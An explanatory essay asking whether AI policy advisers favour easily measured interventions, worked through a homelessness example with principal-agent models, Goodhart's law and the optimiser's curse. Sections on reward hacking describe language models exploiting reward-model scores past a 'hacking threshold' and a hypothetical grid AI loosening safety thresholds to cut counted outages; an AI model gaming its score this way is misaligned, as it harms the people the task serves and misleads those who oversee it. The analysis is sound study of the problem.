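# Do AI advisers favour easily measured interventions over structural ones?

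## What the question means

AI systems now help governments, charities and health services decide what to do about homelessness, school dropout, disease and poverty. Here, an AI adviser is any such system whose recommendations, rankings or scores people use to choose an intervention. The worry is that AI advisers favour interventions whose effects are easy to count, such as handing out bednets, over changes to laws, institutions and prices, but whether they do is an open question. The effects of these structural changes are often slow to appear and spread thinly over a great many people.

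Consider a city with a fixed budget and a growing number of residents who live in their cars. The council could open a supervised car park, where people sleep behind a fence with a guard, toilets and a caseworker. Or it could put the money into something that produces more housing: grants to owners who turn empty buildings into flats, say, or the planning work that has to come before builders may put up apartments on streets the law now reserves for single houses. It asks an AI adviser which to fund. (When Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, put a similar choice to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the model picked the car park and a local expert picked conversion grants.)

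The car park is easy to report on because staff can count vehicles every night and, with more trouble, record where people go when they leave. UC San Diego's *Evaluation of Jewish Family Service of San Diego’s Safe Parking Program* uses county records and interviews to study a programme that had grown from 30 spaces to 231. The researchers judged the lots a useful tool but added that raising incomes and making housing cheaper are critical for dealing with the root cause.

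The effect of more housing is harder to measure. *Upzoning Modestly Increases Housing Supply and Affordability, Study Says* (Brasuell, 2023) reports on a study of American cities that linked looser land-use rules with a 0.8% rise in housing supply within three to nine years. In a city of 100,000 homes, that would be 800 more, far more than the 231 parking spaces. But most would go to people who would never have slept in a car, and nobody could tell which of those people had freed a cheaper flat for someone who would have. Pew (2026), an American research organisation, compared four cities. Between 2017 and 2022, Minneapolis added 11.9% to its housing and homelessness there fell by 13%, while Phoenix added 6.3% and homelessness rose by 54%. Houston and Tucson fit the same pattern, but four cities are too few to separate the effect of new homes from that of other changes.

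More than 25 American states have passed laws to get more homes built. *Measuring the Impact of State Pro-Housing Policies* (Schuetz, 2026) lists six obstacles to finding out whether these laws work. States pass them in bundles, so it is hard to separate the effects of one law from those of another. Loopholes can weaken a law that looks strong, and California spent about ten years closing them in its rules allowing small second homes on existing plots. It is often unclear when a law starts to affect building. For some types of home, there is no good count of how many are built each year. Legislators who pass such a law might have found other ways to increase building without it. Interest rates, tariffs and local demand also change at the same time.

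### Three kinds of adviser

Whether the city can even put its question to an AI adviser depends on which kind it has.

Risk predictors use people's records to estimate how likely each person is to suffer some outcome. *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* (Díaz, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) describes one that draws on health, court, employment and housing records when somebody first enters a shelter. Of the 1% of people it ranked highest, 41% went on to prolonged homelessness, compared with 12.5% of everyone who entered. A score like this helps officials decide who should get the next vacant flat. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that better targeting makes each unit go further, "but the unit still has to exist", and the score has no bearing on whether to build more.

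An optimiser searches a set of possible policies for the one with the best score, so it can only choose policies its designers put in the set. The system discussed in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) assigns people in Los Angeles to housing resources so that as many as possible leave homelessness, within limits of supply and fairness. It takes the stock of housing as given. Burgess, Singham and Rhodes-Leader, in *Time-Varying Capacity Planning for Designing Large-Scale Homeless Care Systems*, treat the stock as something to choose. They model Alameda County, California, as a queue in which people wait outdoors until shelter or housing comes free, and those in shelter stay there until housing does. The optimiser varies how much shelter and housing the county pays for over time to reduce the number of people outdoors within a cost limit. It can compare housing with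 shelter, but it can't compare either with a new zoning code because its designers did not include one. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) describes the move from prediction to optimisation as a shift from who the clients are to what services are available to them. That shift still leaves out the question of what services or laws there should be.

Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language, can be given the city's question without rewording. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) rates drafting as perhaps what they currently do best in policymaking, and a draft can propose a zoning code as easily as a car park or a grant. This makes them the most informative kind of AI adviser to test, because if a language model never recommends zoning reform, the omission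 needs explaining, whereas the same omission by a risk predictor only reflects what it was designed to do.

### Two distinctions

A targeted intervention is delivered to identified people or households, whereas a structural intervention changes the rules, institutions, prices or surroundings in which people act. Measurability is how cheaply, soon and precisely researchers can count an intervention's effects and attribute those effects to it. Both kinds of intervention can be easy or hard to measure, but people often treat "easy to measure" and "aimed at individuals" as one property because many familiar programmes have both.

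| | Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Bednets: give them to some villages first and compare malaria cases | Mentoring for teenagers: the hoped-for benefit is a steadier adult life |
| Structural | A tobacco tax or a ban on leaded petrol: sales figures and blood tests register the change | Civil service reform: small gains across everything a state does, over decades |

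The lower left cell matters most to the argument because it shows that a structural policy can have an easily measured effect. A ban on leaded petrol reaches everyone who breathes near a road and is about as structural as a policy can be, yet a laboratory can measure lead in the blood to the microgram. Mentoring is the opposite case. It involves one known adult and one known teenager, and researchers have run trials of it, but school grades and attendance capture only part of what a mentor is for.

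The city's two options are in opposite corners of this table, the car park at top left and the zoning change at bottom right, so they differ in both properties. An adviser that picks the car park may prefer measurable results, help for identified people over reform, or help that arrives this winter over help that arrives in six years. The choice alone can't show which. A cleaner test would hold one property constant, for instance by comparing a tobacco tax with civil service reform, or bednets with mentoring.

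Real options also don't always fit neatly into one cell. Conversion grants are structural because they change owners' financial incentives, but the flats are easy to count. And a nightly count of vehicles in the car park, even if exact, doesn't show how many of the people in them would have found a home anyway.

### What would count as bias

Measurability bias means preferring an option because its effects are easier to measure, beyond what the difference in evidence justifies. It is clearest when two options have the same expected value given all the evidence, but one is easier to measure. An option's expected value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely each is. Over many such pairs, an unbiased adviser should choose the more measurable option about half the time, and a biased one will choose it much more often.

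An example with invented numbers shows how to measure the bias. Suppose the car park would get between 25 and 35 people into homes and the housing scheme between 0 and 90, with an average of 30 for each, and the adviser picks the car park. We can then raise the housing scheme's average until the adviser switches. If it switches at 45, it is in effect giving up 15 people housed, half of the car park's average, for a result that is easier to count.

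Calling two options tied requires two conditions. First, "all the evidence" must include how weak some of the evidence is. If a small, badly controlled study suggests that a scheme will house 60 people, a sensible estimate of the expected value is closer to what similar schemes have achieved, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. Second, the value must be measured by what matters to whoever is choosing. A council that could not survive an outright failure may reasonably accept a somewhat lower expected result in exchange for a narrower range of outcomes, and the calculation should include that preference from the start.

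A tally of recommendations therefore proves little. An adviser that recommends the better-measured option 80 times in 100 may do so because that option really was better 80 times. This is plausible, because an intervention that has succeeded in several good studies has passed a test that an untried one has never faced. Measurement can also show that a structural option has only a modest effect, as the 0.8% estimate for zoning does, and an adviser that rates zoning reform lower because of it is using the evidence properly. A tally can also miss a real bias. An adviser could recommend structural reform every time and still have a measurability bias, if it always chose the tobacco tax and never civil service reform.

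### Three routes by which bias could enter

One route is the objective, the score that designers build or train a system to raise. That score is nearly always a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of health systems that choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Costs are readily available from billing records, but health is not. Costs follow need only roughly, since a sick person who never gets to a doctor costs very little. In the Alameda County model, the score depends partly on how many people are unsheltered. A council that wanted to add the car park to that model would first have to decide whether a person asleep in a guarded car counts as sheltered, and that decision could easily determine what the model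 recommends.

Language models are also shaped by a score of this sort, though indirectly. During training, a second model, called a reward model, scores candidate answers, and these scores determine which kinds of answer the training reinforces. If the reward model scores answers with figures more highly, training will push the adviser towards options that come with figures, even if no one intended it.

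The general worry about proxies is much older than AI. Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 when writing about monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell in the same decade, holds that the more weight decision-makers put on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and distort the work it is meant to track.

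Bias could also come in through the evidence base, the studies and data an adviser uses to make its estimates. Much of the most trusted evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign an intervention by lot so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to it. A programme in Los Angeles County shows why researchers do this. The county's Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a risk predictor to find people who may be about to lose their homes, then offers them money and a caseworker. Nobody can know afterwards whether a given person would have become homeless without the help (Los Angeles Times, 2025). California Policy Lab's *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* compared 335 people who enrolled during the pilot with 1,285 who were on the same list and did not. Those who enrolled were 71% less likely to use street outreach or interim housing over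 the next 18 months. But people who answer an unexpected call from the county and sign up may differ in many ways from people who don't, and statistical adjustment can only account for recorded differences. The programme has more demand than places, so since February 2023 staff have picked people for outreach at random, with results due in 2027 (California Policy Lab, 2024).

Researchers cannot randomly assign a zoning code to individual households, because a city has one code that applies to everybody. Schuetz argues that policymakers need careful descriptions of the new housing laws soon, not only "gold standard" evaluations in ten years. Until one or the other arrives, an adviser has more evidence about the prevention unit than about the law. Reporting that difference accurately is not bias, but it would be an error to treat the absence of a trial as a finding of no effect.

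The remaining possible source of bias is how people present options to an adviser and grade its answers. A council officer might give a cost per person for the car park but a paragraph of argument for the housing scheme, and that difference in format alone could sway the answer. Grading can also sway answers, though less visibly. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, had language models draft recommendations for care homes, fostering services and child protection agencies, using 493 human-written recommendations from 110 British and American reports as the reference. They measured the drafts' overlap with the human text and also had them graded by AI judges (language models that grade or compare the answers of other models) and a panel of experts.

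One of the human-written recommendations asks an agency to produce a seven-minute briefing and top tips on how practitioners should act on gut feelings. An inspector could check within a month whether the agency had done this. A model that proposed smaller caseloads instead might well be giving better advice, but its draft would share few words with the human recommendation and would score low on a measure of word overlap. The AI judges might also have scored it low, because they compared each draft with the same human text. Only the experts also rated each draft against the evidence that had prompted the recommendation, which gave them grounds to rate the caseload proposal well.

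## Formal models of optimising only what is measured

By the early 1990s, economists had shown in models of employee pay that when part of a job is hard to measure, rewarding the rest can do more harm than good. Computer scientists have since adapted this theory to AI systems. In both versions, the effect depends heavily on whether the measured and unmeasured outcomes compete for the same resources or improve together.

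### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and drill the basic skills tested instead.

In the model, a school sets a teacher's pay, and the teacher divides effort between drilling basic skills and running debates that teach children to think. The school benefits from both but can observe only a test score, which equals the effort spent on drilling plus random noise. It can therefore offer only a fixed salary plus a bonus of α per unit of score. The teacher chooses the split that leaves them best off. Teachers enjoy teaching up to a point, after which more effort becomes a burden, so they run some debates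 even without a bonus.

The bonus's effect on the debates depends on how the two tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes further effort easier. A teacher who has drilled fractions all morning may have little energy left for a debate, in which case the two are substitutes.

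Suppose each extra hour of drilling leads the teacher to drop k hours of debate. If an extra hour of drilling is worth B₁ to the school and an extra hour of debate is worth B₂, the school's net gain from one more hour of drilling is

B₁ − k·B₂

The teacher keeps drilling until the personal cost of another hour equals the bonus. The school wants the teacher to stop when that cost equals the net gain to the school, so if the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus is B₁ − k·B₂. Suppose an hour of drilling is worth 3 (B₁) and an hour of debate is worth 4 (B₂). If drilling displaces no debate (k = 0), the best bonus is 3. If each hour of drilling displaces half an hour of debate, the best bonus falls to 1, and if it displaces three-quarters of an hour, the best bonus is zero. If it displaces more than that, the school would do better to penalise high scores. If the tasks are complements, so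 that an hour of drilling adds half an hour of debate, the best bonus rises to 5.

A noisy test also makes the teacher's pay a gamble. The full formula is

α = (B₁ − k·B₂) / (1 + r·σ²·c)

where r is the teacher's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c is how steeply the cost of drilling rises once the teacher has adjusted the debates. More noise pushes the bonus towards zero but never past it. Only the displaced debates can make the best bonus zero or negative.

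Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the worker has no aversion to risk. In their example, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder finds an hour spent on speed and an hour spent on detail equally burdensome, so any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads them to put all their effort into speed. With a fixed wage, the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how to divide them, so the owner can ask for the best division.

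This proof assumes that the builder does some work without a bonus and follows instructions when indifferent. Where those assumptions fail, the principal can, for example, put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A council could similarly give housing reform a separate budget, so that its money can't be moved to a car park with high nightly counts.

### An objective that names only some of what matters

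Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replace the employee with an AI system and the bonus with an objective. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the system an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world until it can't score any higher on that objective.

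Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unnamed attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an unnamed attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute and improve the score, so the process would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result is not necessarily disastrous, or even suboptimal. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unnamed attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less, or requires giving up more, than the one before.

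They illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but the objective they give it includes only the first two. As the system optimises these two, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. Choosing a better pair of attributes would delay this loss but not prevent it.

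### Ten units of money

A council budget is a milder case, because nobody can spend less than nothing on housing reform. Suppose the council has ten units of money. It spends m on a programme whose results it can measure and u on one whose results it can't, and the true value of the two together is

V = 2√m + 3√u

Because of the square roots, the first unit spent on either programme does more good than the tenth. The same amount of money does 50% more good in the unmeasured programme than in the measured one.

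An adviser that maximises only the measured results spends all ten units on the measured programme, which gives V = 2√10, or 6.32. At the best split, a little more money would add the same value in either programme. It adds 1/√m per unit in the measured programme and 1.5/√u in the unmeasured one, and these are equal when u is 2.25 times m. The best split is therefore m = 3.08 and u = 6.92, which gives V = 11.40, so the adviser loses 45% of the value available.

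An equal split gives 11.18, only 2% below the best, and requires no knowledge of what either programme achieves. With diminishing returns, getting the proportions somewhat wrong lowers the result only slightly, while spending nothing on a valuable programme lowers it much more.

Suppose each unit spent on m also produces half a unit of u. Conversion grants might work like this, since each flat the council counts also slightly eases rents for people who aren't in its figures. The total amount of u is then (10 − m) + m/2, or 10 − m/2. Putting everything into m gives 2√10 + 3√5 = 13.03, while the best possible value is 13.04, at m = 9.41. The adviser's objective is still incomplete, but pursuing it now does almost no harm.

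The table shows how the loss changes with the size of this spillover.

| Units of u produced by each unit of m | Value if the adviser maximises m | Best possible value | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.32 | 11.40 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 9.32 | 11.60 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 11.07 | 11.97 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 13.03 | 13.04 | 0.04% |

Even a spillover of a tenth removes more than half of the loss. The harm from omitting an important outcome therefore depends on whether that outcome competes with the measured one or improves with it. A supervised car park built on the only plot suitable for flats would compete with housing for land as well as money, so it would do worse than the top row.

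Adding the missing outcome to the objective helps only if its weight is about right. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant system that has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the system trades one off against the other wrongly, it can sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the council example, an objective might give one point for each unit of m and 0.9 points for each unit of u. An adviser maximising it would still put all ten units into m, even though the objective includes both programmes.

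### Remedies within the model

The simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to forbid the system from changing any attribute its objective does not name. Suppose the council already spends 1 unit on m and 5 on u, with 4 unspent, for a value of 8.71. An adviser free to move all the money would lower the value to 6.32. If it has to keep u at 5, it can only add the 4 spare units to m, which raises the value to 11.18. Under this rule, every gain in the objective is a real gain. But someone has to know what to protect, and a policy can affect many things that nobody thought to list.

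Alternatively, the person can revise the objective at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the system might ruin an unnamed attribute for a trivial gain before the first review. It works if the system never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with the reviews. At each review, the person names the attributes that would benefit most from extra resources, then lets the system run briefly before choosing again. If the person combines frequent revision with the ban on side effects, and each time names the attributes with the most and least to gain, the world reaches the best possible state.

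The guarantee is harder to apply to hard-to-measure policies. The model limits how many attributes the objective can include at once, but it assumes that any attribute can be included at some point. A council with no usable measure of u can't fix the problem by adding u to the objective next quarter. It would have to use somebody's judgement of u instead, and the guarantee would then be only as good as that judgement.

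### Does stronger optimisation make things worse?

An incomplete objective can also be useful for a while. Suppose the council starts with m = 1 and u = 9, with no spillover, for a value of 11. Moving money into m raises the value until m reaches 3.08. The value then falls, and drops below 11 once m passes about 5.7. If the council had started with an equal split, even the first transfer into m would have lowered the value.

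*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a similar turning point when a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Past a "hacking threshold", selecting harder on the score lowers the true quality of the chosen answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists three other possible outcomes: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. It also shows that an inaccurate score does no damage if the reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, because the answers are still ranked correctly.

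El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether errors in a measure make optimising it harmful depends on how common very large errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this result to errors that are related to the true value. In their set-up, each option's score is its true value plus an error, and optimising harder means considering only options that score above a higher threshold.

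If values and errors both follow bell curves, and the values vary more than the errors, optimising harder keeps finding better options. For example, if the errors are independent of the values, and the values have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, each extra point of score brings about 0.8 points of true value. The correlation between score and value among the remaining options falls towards zero, but those options keep improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case where huge errors are much more common than huge values, and the largest errors tend to fall on the options worth least. In that case, raising the score drives the true value down to its minimum. A council would be in this position if most of the schemes with the best reported results were worthless and had badly inflated counts.

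*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will become harmful, because nobody can write down the true goal. It treats the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes further than the theorems, which cover particular distributions, and not knowing the distribution of errors doesn't make large errors common. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more cautiously argues that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, so designers need to test a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face.

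Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a much more pessimistic result for very capable systems. They prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective based on outcomes leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In one of their examples, a system managing an electricity grid aims to minimise the number of outages. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which raises the risk of a major blackout. They also prove that even an objective that carries little information can produce an improvement if optimisation is limited by the right amount, which they call "Goldilocks' law". The catastrophe result assumes a vast space of outcomes in which learning the value of one reveals little or nothing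 about most others, and these conditions are far from those of an adviser ranking ten familiar programmes.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the theory of teachers' pay to AI more directly, with computation in place of effort and the evaluation system in place of the bonus. It proves that a system will put too little into any aspect of quality that its evaluation leaves out, whatever the training method. A number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the system's behaviour is driven by the score rather than by goals it has absorbed from its designers.

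The distortion that Wang and Huang call inevitable can be very small. In the council example without spillovers, if the evaluation gives m its correct weight of 2 and ignores u, the adviser acts as if u had a weight of 3(1 − λ). The resulting budget is worth 7.66 at λ = 0.9 and 10.75 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.1 it is worth 11.39, almost the same as the best value of 11.40. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the effect also weakens when work on a measured aspect improves an unmeasured one, as in the spillover table.

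Their more worrying prediction is that evaluation will cover a shrinking share of what needs checking as systems use more tools. Each new tool can interact with all the existing ones, so the number of things to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets grow more slowly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related "measurability gap" between the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to verify. For instance, a language model can draft a new zoning code in minutes, but finding out whether the code produces more housing takes years.

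### Where language models depart from the theory

All these results apply only to a system that pursues some score, and the most extreme ones also require the score to stay fixed while the system maximises it. An optimiser that allocates a budget using a fixed formula fits this description well, but a language model giving advice may not fit it at all.

The model is trained on several scores in succession, and developers can change them between versions. Training also doesn't make the model maximise any of these scores perfectly. Maier and colleagues give three reasons: a model of limited size can't represent every possible behaviour, its training data are only a sample of the situations in which it will be used, and training stops before it finds the best solution. The model's recommendations to a council may depend as much on the text it learned from as on any score.

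It is also unclear what trade-off an AI adviser would face. The teacher gives up debates because they take effort that could go to measured work, but a language model can write about zoning as easily as about car parks. The length of its answer and the computation behind it are limited, but those limits are separate from the council's budget. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts more generally that incentive design, which economists developed for people, will work well on AI agents whose decisions are hard to interpret.

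Even if a language model did maximise its training score, that score would rate its answers rather than count the people housed, and answers that cite figures would not necessarily score higher. If a reward model gave higher scores to discussions of root causes, it would push advice towards zoning reform, and the same theorems would then imply too little attention to programmes with good measurements. The theory takes the reward model's scoring as given, so finding out what a particular reward model favours requires experiments.

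## When preferring the well-measured option is right

An adviser that cares about every outcome, measured or not, may still do best by choosing the option with better evidence, because estimates contain errors. Someone who compares many options and takes the one with the highest estimate has probably picked one whose estimate is too high, and estimates for poorly measured options can be the furthest off.

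### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) goes through their simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each value with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to disappoint by 0.85. With ten options, the expected disappointment rises to 1.54.

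The winning option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

Disappointment falls when the options differ in true value, but by less than the original paper reported. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found an error in their simulation.

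The analyst may still have chosen well. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is excessive optimism about the result, not a bad decision. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated experiments comparing two treatments whose outcomes vary by the same amount. Uncorrected estimates were the best guide to which treatment to use, even when they exaggerated how well it would work. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options are of the same kind, a correction pulls every estimate towards the same average in the same proportion, so their order doesn't change.

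The ranking of options can change when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose a council is considering five programmes and five reforms, each of which would actually produce 2 units of benefit per $1,000. The programmes' estimates have a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.5, and the reforms' estimates have a standard error of 6. A reform will come top about 19 times in 20, with an estimate averaging about 9. An adviser that took the estimates at face value would therefore be strongly biased towards the least precisely measured options.

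### Correcting for noise

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected of such an option before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

m + b·(y − m), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

In the shrinkage formula, y is the raw estimate and s is its standard error. The prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, which describes how much the true values of options of this kind vary. A precise estimate has a weight b close to 1 and barely changes, while a very noisy one has a weight close to 0 and ends up near m.

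Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based an argument about giving on this formula in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

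Karnofsky was replying to people who chose charities by multiplying together several rough guesses and treating the product as the expected value. The philosopher Toby Ord and others pointed out in the comments that his argument was an objection to miscalculating expected value, not to maximising it. Karnofsky also worried, on practical grounds, that if donors reward the highest estimate however weak its basis, charities gain by promising a great deal and disclosing little.

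In his most extreme case, the error in a claim grows as fast as the claim itself. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X with a standard error of X shrinks to X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01, so making an unsupported claim ten times bigger cuts its expected value to about a tenth.

The same formula can settle a choice between a well-measured programme and a reform. Suppose benefits per $1,000 have a prior mean of 2 and standard deviation of 2. Good trials put the programme's benefits at 6, with a standard error of 0.5. A rough calculation puts the reform's at 15, with a standard error of 6.

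| | Raw estimate | Standard error | Standard deviation of prior | Weight on estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.94 | 5.8 |
| Reform | 15 | 6 | 2 | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| Reform, with a wider prior | 15 | 6 | 8 | 0.64 | 10.3 |

With the same prior for both, the programme comes out well ahead, even though the reform's raw estimate is two and a half times as high. An adviser that recommends the programme on these numbers has no measurability bias. But if reforms differ from one another much more than programmes do, with a standard deviation of 8, the reform comes out ahead by an even larger margin. The two are level when the standard deviation for reforms is about 3.8. Two advisers could agree on every study and every formula and still disagree about what to fund, because one thinks this standard deviation is 3 and the other thinks it is 5.

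AI systems that optimise need the same correction. *SAGE* (2026) describes an AI-guided system for improving prompts, the instructions people give to language models. In each cycle, the system adopts the version with the largest measured improvement. Measurement noise was larger than the true differences between versions, so the paper shrinks the reported gains substantially.

### Counting the unmeasured as zero

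An adviser that prefers good evidence can still be biased in three ways. It can count an unmeasured benefit as zero, assume that reforms differ less than they do, or never recommend measuring what is still unknown.

The simplest of these errors is to count an unmeasured benefit as zero. In the example the prior mean is 2, so a reform that nobody has studied has an expected benefit of 2 per $1,000, about twice that of a programme whose benefit good trials estimate at 1. An adviser that counts the reform's benefit as zero will choose the programme.

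The error is harder to notice when researchers have measured only part of an option's benefit. Suppose conversion grants produce flats worth 4 units of benefit per $1,000, and we estimate from similar schemes that their unmeasured effect on other people's rents is worth another 2. The grants are better than a programme worth 5, but an adviser that leaves out the effect on rents will value them at 4 and prefer the other programme.

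The prior mean still has to be realistic. Karnofsky's prior for charities was sceptical because the longer GiveWell examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it usually found. If most reforms of some kind achieve nothing, their prior mean is close to zero, and an adviser that scores an unstudied reform of that kind at zero is nearly right.

### How much do reforms differ?

Five years after his GiveWell essay, Karnofsky argued in *Hits-Based Giving* (2016) for funding projects without strong evidence. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He compares a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 premature deaths with another that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who wants to do the most good should value them equally. Such a funder should also accept projects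 that are more than 90% likely to fail if the successes would be large enough.

One of Karnofsky's historical examples is the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for agricultural research that is widely thought to have started the Green Revolution, the rise in crop yields often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. Another is Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist who was by one account the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky thinks most such successes had no strong evidence predicting them, so a funder that insisted on such evidence would have missed them. He adds that work to influence policy is inherently hard to test in advance.

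He also noticed that staff at his own organisation, Open Philanthropy, may avoid a grant whose case is complicated and hard to summarise if they expect to defend it in public. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff recommend grants in internal documents and left the public explanation until decision-makers had approved the basic idea. A language model that must justify each recommendation in a paragraph could similarly favour whatever is easiest to defend.

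Karnofsky's two essays are compatible, because a funder can use a narrow prior for charities that deliver familiar services and a much wider one for research or policy, where a few projects may account for most of the good. Estimates of the gains from economic growth are one reason to use the wider prior for some institutional reforms. An adviser that used the narrow prior for everything would prefer the reform in the table above to the programme only if the reform's raw estimate were at least about 40.

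Widening the bell curve is a crude way to allow for rare successes, because it makes large effects common in both directions. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 8, about 40% of reforms would do harm. A fat-tailed distribution, in which most options have small effects and a few have enormous ones, may be more realistic. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) shows that, with fat tails, an analyst should shrink modest results hard, since they are probably luck, but leave very large ones almost alone. Assuming a bell curve when the tails are fat can produce large errors.

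The next table applies this to reforms whose estimates have a standard error of 6. In the last column, nine in ten reforms come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest come from one with a standard deviation of 20. Both curves have a mean of 2.

| Raw estimate | Adjusted, standard deviation of 2 | Adjusted, standard deviation of 8 | Adjusted, one reform in ten from the wide curve |
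|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 3.3 | 10.3 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 13.5 | 12.2 |

The programme, at 5.8, is still slightly better than the reform with an estimate of 15, but it is much worse than one with an estimate of 20. If reforms are like this, a good adviser will turn down most of the poorly measured ones and back the few with exceptionally high estimates.

### Wide priors can justify almost anything

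A wider prior brings the adjusted estimate closer to the raw one, and an enthusiast can produce a high raw estimate for almost any scheme. Karnofsky warned in 2011 against claiming a weak prior in order to take rough figures literally. He argued that people know a good deal about what actions usually achieve and ought to use that knowledge.

The historical examples don't settle how wide the prior should be, because they are all successes. Karnofsky acknowledges this in a footnote, but replies that he did not pick these funders from a huge number of possibilities, since each would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. But a list of famous successes doesn't show how often such grants fail, and the argument depends on that rate. If the risky grant in his example had a 2% chance of success instead of 10%, it would prevent 100 deaths on average, a fifth as many as the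 safe one. A funder could not easily tell from experience which figure was right, because even at 10% there is about a one in eight chance that its first 20 grants would all fail.

Internet companies can estimate the prior from their own records because they run thousands of similar experiments. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at Meta that adjusts shrinkage for each experiment, partly to limit the damage if the prior is wrong. The prior for a zoning reform can't be estimated from records in the same way, because nobody has thousands of comparable reforms. Ben-Haim raises the general problem of where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

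The choice can matter a great deal even for health charities, where data are better. David Barry, a reader of GiveWell's blog, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the best 5% of charities in its field. He found that a typical charity in that field would save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and for about $4,500 if they differed by a factor of 10,000.

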